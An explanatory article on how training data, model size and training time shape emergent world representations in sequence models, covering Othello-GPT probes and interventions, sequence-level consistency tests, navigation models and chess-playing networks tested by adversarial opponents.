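# How Data, Model Size and Training Time Shape World Representations in Sequence Models

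## What is an emergent world representation, and how is its quality measured?

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a list of items, such as the words of a text or the moves of a game, and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. During training, the model predicts the next item in sequences from a large collection. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that define its calculations, many times over, each time so that the item that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability. Large language models are first trained this way on text.

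The network is trained only to predict the next item, but most sequences record something beyond the items themselves. A list of moves records a game on a board, and a list of turns records a trip through a city. The world state is the set of facts about what the sequence records at a given moment, such as which disc lies on which square. In some trained networks, an observer can read the world state from the network's internal numbers, although nobody supplied it during training. This readable information is a world representation, and researchers call it emergent when the task did not directly provide it to the network.

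### Othello-GPT

The standard example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two people play Othello with black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore recolour discs several squares away, and the same disc may change colour many times in a game. The written record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, in order, and omits these colour changes.

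Li and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). Each token is converted into a vector of 512 numbers, which eight layers update in turn. In each layer, eight attention heads carry information only from earlier moves to later ones, and a small sub-network processes each position separately. The numbers in the vector at a given position after a given layer are called activations. A last step turns the final vector into a probability for each of the 60 squares. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the model has 25.3 million weights, far fewer than current language models.

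The network was trained on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves, so it had no strategy to copy. It never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. All its weights, including the 60 token vectors, started at random values, so it had to learn even that C4 borders B4 from the games. Researchers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point during training, and a series of checkpoints shows when a representation forms.

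On Othello games held back from training, the trained network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of positions. The figure was 93.29% before training, and 5.17% for another network trained on expert games. Memorizing whole games cannot explain the low error. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never opened on C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error was still only 0.02%. Some of the test boards could have appeared in training through other move orders, as they point out, but the move sequences themselves could not.

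### Probes, and the baseline they need

Legal play does not reveal how the network arrives at its moves. To look inside, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take the activations as input and predict the state of a square, while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the vector of 512 activations and W holds three weights for each of them. The product Wx gives three weighted sums, one each for "black", "white" and "empty", and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. A two-layer probe puts one more step in between:

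p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ forms a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results. The zeroing lets the probe express conditions ("this, but only if that") that no single weighted sum can. Li and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of their examples and counted errors on the other 20%. For a continuous quantity such as latitude, the probe is a regression, usually scored by R², the share of the variance in held-out items that its predictions account for.

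An error rate means little without something to compare it with. About 53% of the squares in this data were empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" would err 47% of the time. The more demanding comparison is a network of the same design whose weights are still random. Such a network scrambles the moves but does not erase them, and a probe can recover a good deal from the scramble. Whether a square is occupied, for instance, follows from a simple sum over the moves so far. The error rates in percent, after five of the eight layers, were these:

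| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random weights | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear, trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Two-layer, random weights | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Two-layer, trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The linear probe has an error rate of 20.4% on the trained network, compared with 47% for constant guessing, but this is only about six percentage points better than its result on a network with random weights. The two-layer probe does hardly better than the linear one on the random network, while on the trained network its error drops to 1.7% at the seventh layer. Training has therefore made information available that so small a classifier could not extract from the moves alone. Repeating the experiment a hundred times with different random seeds changed the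 figures by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point, so the differences are not noise.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, later turned this reasoning into a definition. Let α be the process that turns the world into input, f₁ the part of the network up to some layer, and g a readout from that layer. The layer contains a world model if g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w of the world, where φ is a description that people can understand, such as the board. Both g and φ must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, because a complex enough g could compute the board from a bare list of moves. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function recovers φ(w) directly from the input, and as emergent, which here does not mean "sudden", only if none recovers it from the output. When "equally simple" is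 hard to compare across spaces of different size, they suggest using the random network as a practical test of whether the world model is learned. In practice the equalities hold only approximately, and researchers must judge how close is close enough.

### Black or white, mine or theirs

Li and colleagues concluded from the table that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained weights but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by whether it was black or white. In their tests, a linear probe for "black, white or empty" stayed at about 75% accuracy. The accuracy of a linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" rose through the layers to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7%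 of the two-layer colour probe.

A little algebra shows why the wording matters. Let s = +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and s = −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t = +1 if it is black's turn and t = −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when s × t = +1 and white when s × t = −1. Suppose the activations hold s along one direction and t along another. A weighted sum of the activations can recover s or t, but not their product. The direction that signals "black" on black's turns signals "white" on white's turns, so the two cancel when a linear probe is fitted to both. A two-layer probe can compute the product, which is very likely what the successful probes of 2022 did.

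The relative coding also suits the task because the network has to predict both players' moves, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that use only the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others that use only the opponent's.

Relabelling the squares therefore raised the measured quality of the same activations from mediocre to nearly perfect. A low probe score can mean that the information is missing, or that it is present but encoded in terms that don't match the probe's labels. This ambiguity affects any comparison between networks. If a larger network scores higher on a fixed probe, it may represent more of the world, or it may only represent it in a form the probe can read more easily.

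High scores need the same suspicion. Random weights are one baseline, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a stricter one. Garg's "floor" is the best prediction from a summary that records which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never works out a flip. On random games this floor already reaches 80% accuracy for black, white and empty. The linear colour probe, at 74% in Garg's measurements, falls below it and so gives no evidence that the network computes flips at all. The linear mine-or-theirs probe reaches 99% against a floor of 81%. Garg expresses such results as a share of the room above the floor,

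(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

and since the moves fix the board completely, the ceiling is 1 and the share comes to 92%. A cleverer summary that guessed at flips would raise the floor and shrink that figure, as Garg concedes, though it would have to guess very well to close a gap of this size. The random network in the paper by Nanda and colleagues is less useful as a yardstick. Its probes scored only 34 to 37%, worse than a constant answer of "empty", and far from the random-weight results of Li and colleagues.

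The finding holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported that all of them learned to represent the board, with similar features.

### Editing the board inside the network

A probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. The board state might be encoded in one part of the activations while the predictions depend on another. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the original nonlinear probes may have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the activations.

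An intervention tests for use. The experimenter edits the activations in the middle of the calculation so that they stand for a different board, then checks whether the predicted moves fit the new board or the old one. Li and colleagues let their two-layer probe guide the edit:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from the target board, and α sets the size of each step. Repeated steps change the activations until the probe reads, say, a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. The researchers edited the activations at the latest move from the fourth layer through the eighth, because otherwise later layers restore the old board from the unedited activations at earlier moves.

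Each edit was scored by taking as many of the network's top-ranked predictions as the edited board has legal moves, then counting the false inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the network could not have learned what to play on such boards from any training game.

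Nanda and colleagues edited the model's board representation without gradient descent, by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. The vector was the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with 2.73. That such a simple edit works makes it unlikely that the probe, rather than the model, was computing the board state, and the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board representation is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets.

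The board representation still does not fully explain how the network picks its moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which probes first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer at which the network's top predictions first matched the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the predictions sometimes matched at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read, and this happened more often as the game went on. One possible reason is that few squares remain empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut is enough. Editing the board representation still steered the predictions in end games, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board representation and shortcuts.

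### Four measures that can disagree

Probe accuracy, legal-move error and interventions all examine the network at a single point in a sequence. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, added a fourth kind of measure, the sequence-level test, which checks whether a model's predictions over many moves fit one consistent world. The model should allow the same continuations after two games that reach the same board, and the continuations it allows should differ at some later point if the boards are different.

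Their argument for it starts from a simplified Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A "model" that gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever has happened so far, contains no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. Legal-move error can therefore be close to zero because the rules are lenient.

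Othello-GPT's error rate also depends on how it is measured. The network's top-ranked move is almost never illegal, but Cao and colleagues added up the probability it assigns to all illegal moves and found that the total grows during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A program that samples moves from these probabilities would break the rules far more often than one that always takes the top move.

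A model can even score well on probes and make legal predictions without representing a coherent world. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted valid turns nearly 100% of the time, and their activations appeared to encode the current location. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' output had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets.

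In chess, a probe can decode a board state that the network may not use. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games and tested them against opponents that played only legal moves but tried to provoke illegal replies. Every network could be made to play illegal moves. One opponent chose whichever move most increased the error of a linear board probe, which should have been an effective strategy if the network relied on the board that the probe reads. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this opponent succeeded in 54% of attempts, while one that moved at random succeeded in 67%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks. The clean result in Othello therefore doesn't guarantee a similar result in other games, let alone in text.

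One weakness of sequence-level tests is that the tester has to set a probability threshold above which a continuation counts as allowed, because a trained network gives every item some probability, however small. Balogh and Jelasity object that any such threshold is arbitrary. Researchers also disagree about what "model" should mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it by the network's internals. They point out that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly, but find it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues define it by output alone, so a network whose output is bad enough has not recovered the world by their definition, even if it has a world model in the internal sense and uses it badly.

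### What an experimenter can change

Othello-GPT is one model of one size, from one finished training run on one set of 20 million random games. Data, model size and training time can all vary. The data can differ in who or what chose the moves, in the number of games, and in coverage, which is how many of the possible boards and transitions the games visit. Model size is the number of weights, which grows with the number of layers and the length of the vectors. Training time is the number of updates to the weights, and researchers can study its effect by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

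The effects of data, model size and training time are easy to confuse. Training on ten times as many games also means ten times as many updates, unless the experimenter makes fewer passes through the data. And when a small network fails to represent the board, it may have been too small, or its training may have stopped too soon.

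## Why did random games teach Othello better than expert games?

The network trained on 20 million random games did better on every measure than the one trained on expert games, even though the expert players had chosen their moves to win. Li and colleagues took the expert games from two online archives of tournament records, 7,605 from one and 132,921 from the other. They trained the expert-play network on a random 80% of these, about 112,000 games, and gave it the same design as the random-play network.

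The expert-play network's top prediction was illegal in 5.17% of positions, or about one in 19, against one in 10,000 for the random-play network. The board was also harder to read from the expert-play network. Li and colleagues got their best result after its fourth layer, where a two-layer probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six of the 64. The best result for the random-play network was 1.7%, or about one square. The choice of labels is unlikely to explain the gap, since a two-layer probe can handle either coding. Still, 9.4% is far below the roughly 25% error rate for a network with random weights, so the expert-play network had learned a good deal about the board, though much less accurately than the random-play network.

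Li and colleagues edited the state of one square at a time in each network's activations and recorded how far the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the random-play network, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the expert-play network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it was predicting good moves and not just legal ones. The results are maps of individual positions, so they illustrate the difference between the networks but do not measure it.

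### The coverage argument

The usual explanation is coverage. It starts from what a network has to learn in a single position. Let p(a) be the share of cases in which the players in the data choose move a, and q(a) the probability that the network gives it. Training reduces the quantity

Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

which is zero only when q equals p for every move. In random play, p(a) is 1/n for each of the n legal moves and zero for every illegal one. To match these numbers the network has to find exactly the legal moves.

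Suppose there are ten legal moves, and the network gives one a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%. The sum is about 0.37, which is a large error for training to correct. Now suppose the players are experts and the move is a blunder they make once in a thousand games. If the network underrates it by the same factor of 100, the sum is about 0.0036, a hundred times smaller. Training hardly corrects this error, so the network ends up treating a legal blunder much like an illegal move.

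Balogh and Jelasity raise the same problem for networks trained on strong chess games. Vafa says in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random players show "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make".

Expert games also cover only a small part of the possible boards, because sensible players avoid the rest. Training never corrects the network on boards outside that part, so a rule of thumb that works in expert games can survive even if it is not a rule of Othello. Random games reach boards that sensible players would not, where the rule of thumb fails and training can correct it. *Agentic Large Language Models* states the general idea that a model recovers the structure of its world as far as the data force it to.

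Random and expert games also differ in how much the route to a board matters. In random games, the next move depends only on the board and whose turn it is, so knowing the earlier moves as well doesn't improve predictions. Expert records mix players of different strength and style. An unusual opening is a clue to who is playing, so the best predictor of expert moves would use it even when another opening leads to the same board. A network trained on expert games therefore gains less from discarding the route and keeping only the board.

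The training data don't need to contain anything close to every possible game. The network that Li and colleagues trained on a "skewed" set, with no C5 openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. The four opening moves are reflections or rotations of one another, so the remaining games still contained every kind of capture, on every part of the board. The data seem to need this variety of captures and boards. But we can't infer much about expert play from this result, because leaving out C5 removed one branch of the game tree and kept all the bad moves in the others, whereas expert players avoid bad moves in every branch.

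### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turned each half of their sequence-level test into a metric and applied both metrics to both Othello networks. Here a network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in the continuation a probability above 1%.

The compression metric compares what a network accepts after two records that lead to the same board. For example, in the notation of Li and colleagues, the records C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both leave black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4. White then has two legal moves, C4 and E6. Suppose a network gives E6 a probability of 20% after one record and 0.5% after the other. It accepts the move after the first record but rejects it after the second, so it scores zero for this pair. In the actual test, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one record and checked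 whether it accepted them all after the other. If it rejected any of them, the pair scored zero. Compression precision is the average score over many boards.

The distinction metric measures whether a network separates boards that differ. White has the same three legal replies, C4, C6 and E6, whether Black opens with C5 or D6, so a list of legal next moves cannot show whether a network tells the two boards apart. The difference appears one move later, because the continuation "C6, C7" is legal only after the C5 opening, where Black's discs on C5 and C7 trap the white disc on C6. After the D6 opening, there is no black disc on C5, so Black cannot play C7.

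Let B be the set of all the shortest continuations of this kind, which Vafa and colleagues call the boundary between the boards. Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of continuations that the network accepts after the two records. Then

distinction recall = |B ∩ (A₁ \ A₂)| / |B|

where A₁ \ A₂ holds the continuations accepted after the first record but not the second. A network gets credit for "C6, C7" only if it accepts it after C5 and rejects it after D6. Distinction precision is the reverse check. It takes the shortest continuations that the network accepts after the first record only, and gives the share that are really legal from the first board only. The full sets are far too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues estimated both scores from samples of 30 continuations.

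| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Expert play | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random play | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-play scores are close to perfect on a very strict test. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves each give a network about 1,500 chances to be inconsistent on each board. A network that was consistent 99.9% of the time, independently at each move, would pass for only about 22% of boards. The expert-play network's score of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since a network could be consistent most of the time and still score close to zero.

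Two features of the test also count against the expert-play network. A legal move counts as rejected if the network gives it a probability below 1%, but a good predictor of expert play might well give a legal blunder about 0.5%. The test boards also came from 1,000 simulated random games, which are unlike the games in the network's training data. Those boards are a fair test of whether the network learned the rules of Othello, but a less fair test of whether it keeps track of the board in expert games.

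The older measures already ranked the two networks in the same order as the new ones. The network trained on expert games made an illegal move in one position out of 19, and the board decoded from it had six wrong squares, so neither result was near-perfect. Vafa and colleagues write that the older measures show the two networks performing similarly, and Cao and colleagues take the result as a sign that near-perfect legality and board decoding can go together with memorized move statistics. Both readings overstate the contrast between the old and new measures.

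### Detours

Vafa and colleagues' detours test shows the practical consequences most clearly. The network plays a game by always choosing its top move, but at each turn the experimenters may replace that move with another legal one. The replacement is either random or, in the "adversarial" version, the legal move that the network ranks lowest. The score is the share of games that contain no illegal move.

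When the network trained on expert games chose all its own moves, every game it produced was legal. When researchers replaced 1% of its moves at random, only 66% of its games were legal, and when they replaced 10%, only 5% were. The network trained on random games produced at least 96% legal games in all these tests, even when researchers replaced half of its moves with the legal moves it ranked lowest.

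The score with 1% of moves replaced is worse than it first appears. A game lasts about 60 moves, so about 55% of the games would contain no replaced move. If those all stayed legal, then only about a quarter of the rest did, even though most of the rest had just one replaced move. The perfect score without replacements may mean very little. A network that always plays its top move from the standard opening plays the same game every time, so if every trial began there, the 100% score comes from a single familiar game.

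Random data also worked better for the Manhattan taxi networks. Vafa and colleagues trained one network on random walks and another on shortest paths between two points. The random-walk network scored 0.50 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the shortest-path network scored 0.10 and 0.20. With 10% random detours, all of the random-walk network's routes were valid, compared with 8% of the shortest-path network's.

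The taxi networks also show that a network with a good map can get a low compression score if it loses track of its position on unfamiliar routes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network on 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection from the activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The errors came later, during long and unusual continuations, when the network's internal signal for the current position became weak. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination further away without changing the original routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The same weakness could account for some of the expert-play Othello network's failures, though its higher probe error suggests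 that it also represents the board less accurately.

### Different games, and far more of them

The coverage argument is plausible, but the original comparison cannot establish it because the random-play set was almost 180 times as large as the expert-play set. The expert-play network may have done worse because of how the moves were chosen, or because it had too few games to learn from.

The amount clearly matters a great deal. Yuan and Søgaard trained their seven models on different numbers of games from the same two collections. These are the legal-move error rates, in percent, for a GPT-2 model that they trained from scratch:

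| Training games | Expert play | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8 | 49.2 |
| 20,000 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| About 120,000 (all expert games) | 5.6 | not tested |
| 200,000 | not tested | 13.6 |
| 2 million | not tested | 10.4 |
| About 20 million (all random games) | not tested | below 0.1 |

With 20,000 games of each kind, GPT-2 and the other six models all had lower error when trained on expert games. Even after 2 million random games, GPT-2's error was almost twice what it was after about 120,000 expert games. On this measure, the advantage of random play appears only somewhere between 2 million and 20 million games, far more than the expert collection contains.

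Legal-move error cannot show whether expert or random games led to better learning of Othello's rules, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on held-out games from the collection it was trained on. Expert games return to familiar positions, where a model can often find a legal move by repeating a common one, while the random-play models had to find legal moves on boards of every kind. Yuan and Søgaard also did not run the compression or detours tests on models trained on equal numbers of games.

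Navigation experiments provide some evidence that the kind of data matters, independently of the amount. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on "noisy" shortest paths, which vary the route as if to allow for traffic. This network had 1.5 billion weights, the same as the random-walk network, but about a third as many training routes (31 million against 91 million). Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but only 17.1% in the noisy-path one. The threefold difference in data probably doesn't explain so large a gap, though it could.

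In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on small grids of named squares, using a million examples for each kind of data. One model predicted the steps of random walks, and the others read a walk through the grid and then produced the shortest path between two squares. In the random-walk model, a linear probe recovered a square's coordinates by the eighth layer with an R² of about 0.93. From that layer on, the researchers could erase the activations at all the earlier direction words without harming the model's answers on longer loops. The shortest-path models depended on those words through all their layers, which suggests they kept retracing the route and never settled on a position. But the models differed in their task as well as their data. Each random walk supplied 120 steps to predict, while a shortest path averaged only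 four squares, and the shortest-path models received no training signal from the walk that came before it.

To tell whether the kind of games or the number of games made the difference in Othello, an experimenter would have to train identical networks on equal numbers of random and expert games, then test both on the same boards. Studies of chess, which has much larger collections of human games, have come closer to this design.

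## Does the variety of the data matter more than its amount?

Players have put billions of chess games online, while the Othello archives held about 140,000 expert games. Chess therefore lets an experimenter increase the number of human games a hundredfold, and a computer can generate any number of random games. Chess also has a richer world state, because each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece. A probe has to choose among 13 answers per square, compared with three in Othello.

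### From 15,000 games to 200,000

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained 12-layer transformers on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games from a single database of good-quality play, so the kind of game stayed the same. They wrote each move as two tokens, the starting square and the destination, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. A tester can therefore check the network without a probe by giving it a list of moves followed by "f1" and seeing which destination it predicts. If a bishop stands on f1 and the network predicts "g1", it has either lost track of the piece or not learned how a bishop moves.

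To ask where a piece stands, Toshniwal and colleagues trained further networks on games in which a letter for the piece, such as N for a knight, preceded some of the moves. The tester could then add "N" and see which square the network named. All the test positions came after 51 to 100 moves that never appeared in training in that order. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Question | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
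|---|---|---|---|
| Legal destination for the piece the player moved next | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Legal destination for another piece that could move | 65.5 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Square of a named piece | 91.3 | 98.2 | 100.0 |

More games of the same kind help, but they help most with the moves that players make. Between the smallest and the largest set of games, the error fell by a factor of eleven for the piece that the player moved next, from 26.0% to 2.3%, but only by a factor of four for other pieces, from 34.5% to 8.1%. The other pieces also had legal moves, but often no sensible ones, so the games contained few examples of those moves.

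Extra information about the board can partly make up for a shortage of games. With 15,000 games, adding the piece letters during training raised the score in the first row from 74.0% to 88.4%, although the test games contained no letters. With 200,000 games, the letters did not improve this score.

### Sixteen million human games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the Othello network trained on expert games had done badly because it had too few of them. He tested this in chess with 16 million games from the online server Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the expert Othello set. He trained one network with 8 layers and 25 million weights, and another with 16 layers and 50 million. Both read games one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), so they had to learn how characters form moves as well as what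 the moves do.

Linear probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. At 99.6%, a probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards, whereas the best probe on the Othello network trained on expert play got about six squares wrong per board.

The networks also used this information. Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. He then checked whether the network's next moves were legal on a board without the piece. In the larger network, the edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. A network can therefore learn a board representation that affects its moves without training on random games.

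The experiment supports Karvonen's suspicion about Othello but does not prove it, because he changed the game as well as the number of games. He did not train the same networks on 100,000 chess games, or on random ones. His earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), describes training other networks on 5 million games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. He included some games against a random opponent, hoping to make the network more robust, but did not measure their effect.

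Human games taught the network about player skill, which random games could not. A linear probe could tell games by weak players (rated below 1550 Elo) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy in the larger network, compared with 69.3% in an untrained one. Information about skill matters when the network plays from unfamiliar positions. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, it won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Random openings don't make chess games more even in general. When Karvonen had two levels of Stockfish play each other, the stronger one won 81.2% of games both with and without random openings.

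The network may have treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicted more weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, and adding a "high skill" direction to the activations brought the win rate back up to 43.2%. Weaker play on strange boards may therefore be poor evidence that the network has stopped tracking the pieces. Illegal moves are better evidence, because even the weakest players in the records make only legal moves.

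### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity came closest to separating the effect of the kind of data from the effect of its amount. They used three sets of random chess games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million) and three sets of purposeful ones: 500,000 games from the database that Toshniwal and colleagues used, 8 million games between Stockfish and other engines, and 16 million Lichess games. All the networks had 12 layers and 86 million weights.

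They trained four networks on each set, each with a different objective. The first learned to predict the next token. The second learned to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every square that piece could legally reach. The other two each combined one of these objectives with a linear board probe, so that training also pushed the network to make the board readable to the probe. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for ordinary next-token prediction.

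Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if its top move is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves. A single illegal reply disproves soundness, and the share of games in which an opponent can draw one indicates how far the network falls short. Their strongest opponent examines the network's probabilities before each turn. If M(b | s, a) is the probability the network gives to reply b after the earlier moves s and a new move a, the opponent plays the legal move a that maximises

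max M(b | s, a), taken over all illegal replies b.

One opponent tries each legal move and picks the one that looks most likely to draw an illegal reply from the network. Other opponents play at random or choose the move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, as in the detours test of Vafa and colleagues. Each network played Black from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from its own training games. An opponent succeeds if the network plays an illegal move or declares the game over when it is not.

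Results are in percent. The last column is for a variant of the strongest opponent that maximises the total probability of all illegal replies instead of the largest single one. "Pieces read correctly" excludes squares that are empty both on the board and in the probe's answer, since these are easy to guess.

| Training games | Legal moves on unseen games | Pieces read correctly | Random opponent succeeds | Total-probability opponent succeeds |
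|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34 | 60 | 95 | 100 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14 | 79 | 85 | 100 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86 | 88 | 67 | 99 |
| Human, 500,000 | 96.40 | 75 | 82 | 100 |
| Engine, 8 million | 99.77 | 89 | 15 | 64 |
| Human, 16 million | 99.85 | 92 | 11 | 48 |

### Random and human games at equal size

With 500,000 games of each kind, training on random games has no general advantage over training on human games, even though random games last longer and so provide more moves (48 million against 37 million). The two networks make almost the same share of legal moves. The board is easier to read from the network trained on human games, and a random opponent succeeds against it less often.

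Balogh and Jelasity measured the first two scores on new games of the kind each network had trained on, so these scores partly reflect how hard each test was, as with the equal-sized Othello sets.

Against the random opponent, both networks face unfamiliar positions. The network trained on random games made an illegal move in 61% of games, compared with 72% for the network trained on human games. The random-game network still failed more often overall, because it wrongly declared the game over in another 25% of games, compared with 3.5% for the human-game network. At equal size, random games therefore taught the rules for moving pieces somewhat better, but left the network worse at recognizing when a game is over.

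Adding games had a much larger effect than changing the kind of data. When the random set grew from 500,000 to 10 million games, the share of games in which the model made an illegal move against a random opponent fell from 61% to 9%. With human games, it fell from 72% for the smaller set to 5% for the larger one. This second comparison is less clean because the kind of play also changed, from good-quality games in the smaller set to ordinary online games in the larger one.

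### Why the human-trained network looks robust

When the training sets are large, networks trained on human or engine games seem to do much better than those trained on random games. The random opponent succeeded in 67% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, but in only 11% against the one trained on 16 million human games. Part of this gap comes from the length of the games. After the opening, games against the random opponent lasted about 50 moves on average for the human-trained network and about 107 for the random-trained one. A network that has learned to play well presumably checkmates a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

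The length matters even more because Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 moves from the training data, and many of their networks suddenly became unreliable once a game passed that point. They take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract board representation that works regardless of a game's length. The GPT-2 design may also contribute, because these networks learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions that no game reached. These untrained vectors could disrupt even a good board representation. Balogh and Jelasity also trained networks of the LLaMA design, which encodes position by rotating vectors instead of learning a separate one for each position. Some of these played legal moves beyond move 150, although they too were less reliable there and made more errors earlier in the game.

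This limit may explain most of the random-trained network's failures against the random opponent. The opponent succeeded in 67% of games, and Balogh and Jelasity attribute 9 percentage points of that to illegal moves and 16 to wrongly declared endings. They don't assign a cause to the other 41 or so points, but failures after move 150 are the most likely explanation. If we count only the illegal moves they identify, both networks made about one per thousand moves. So the network trained on human games probably didn't learn the rules much better than the one trained on random games, but it did learn to finish games early.

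The results for the strongest opponent are harder to explain away. This opponent succeeded in 97% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, and in about 39% against the one trained on 16 million human games. About half of its successes against the network trained on random games were wrongly declared endings. On this evidence alone, the network trained on human games would seem much sounder.

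### Unfamiliar boards

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the human-trained network was safe only because it kept returning to familiar positions. A good player gives high probability to a few sensible moves, and these tend to lead to boards like those in its training games. To test this, they replaced the openings from the training set with random legal moves. These are the percentages of games in which each opponent succeeded against the network trained on 16 million human games:

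| Opponent | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 39 | 67 | 79 | 86 |
| Random | 11 | 24 | 36 | 50 |
| Least likely move | 6 | 17 | 27 | 37 |

The network's weights are the same in every column, so neither the amount of training nor the number of games can explain the rise. After training on sixteen million human games, the network still handled many unusual boards poorly, and its own moves rarely led to them. More games of the same kind might help, but slowly, since people seldom play into such positions.

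The result does not show that training on random games would have been better. Balogh and Jelasity did not test the network trained on random games from the same starting boards, and even from openings like those in its training data, it failed 97% of the time against the strongest opponent.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, provide separate evidence that the boards themselves matter. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full position after every move, including castling rights and whose turn it is. The networks did not have to predict what a player would do, so human players' bias towards good moves could not directly mislead them about the rules, but human games still limited which boards they saw. On new human games, accuracy had largely levelled off by about 18 million weights. On random games cut to the same lengths, differences between network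 designs remained visible up to the largest size, about 43 million weights. Every type of move in the random games, defined by its starting and destination squares, had also appeared in training, but the combinations of moves and boards were new.

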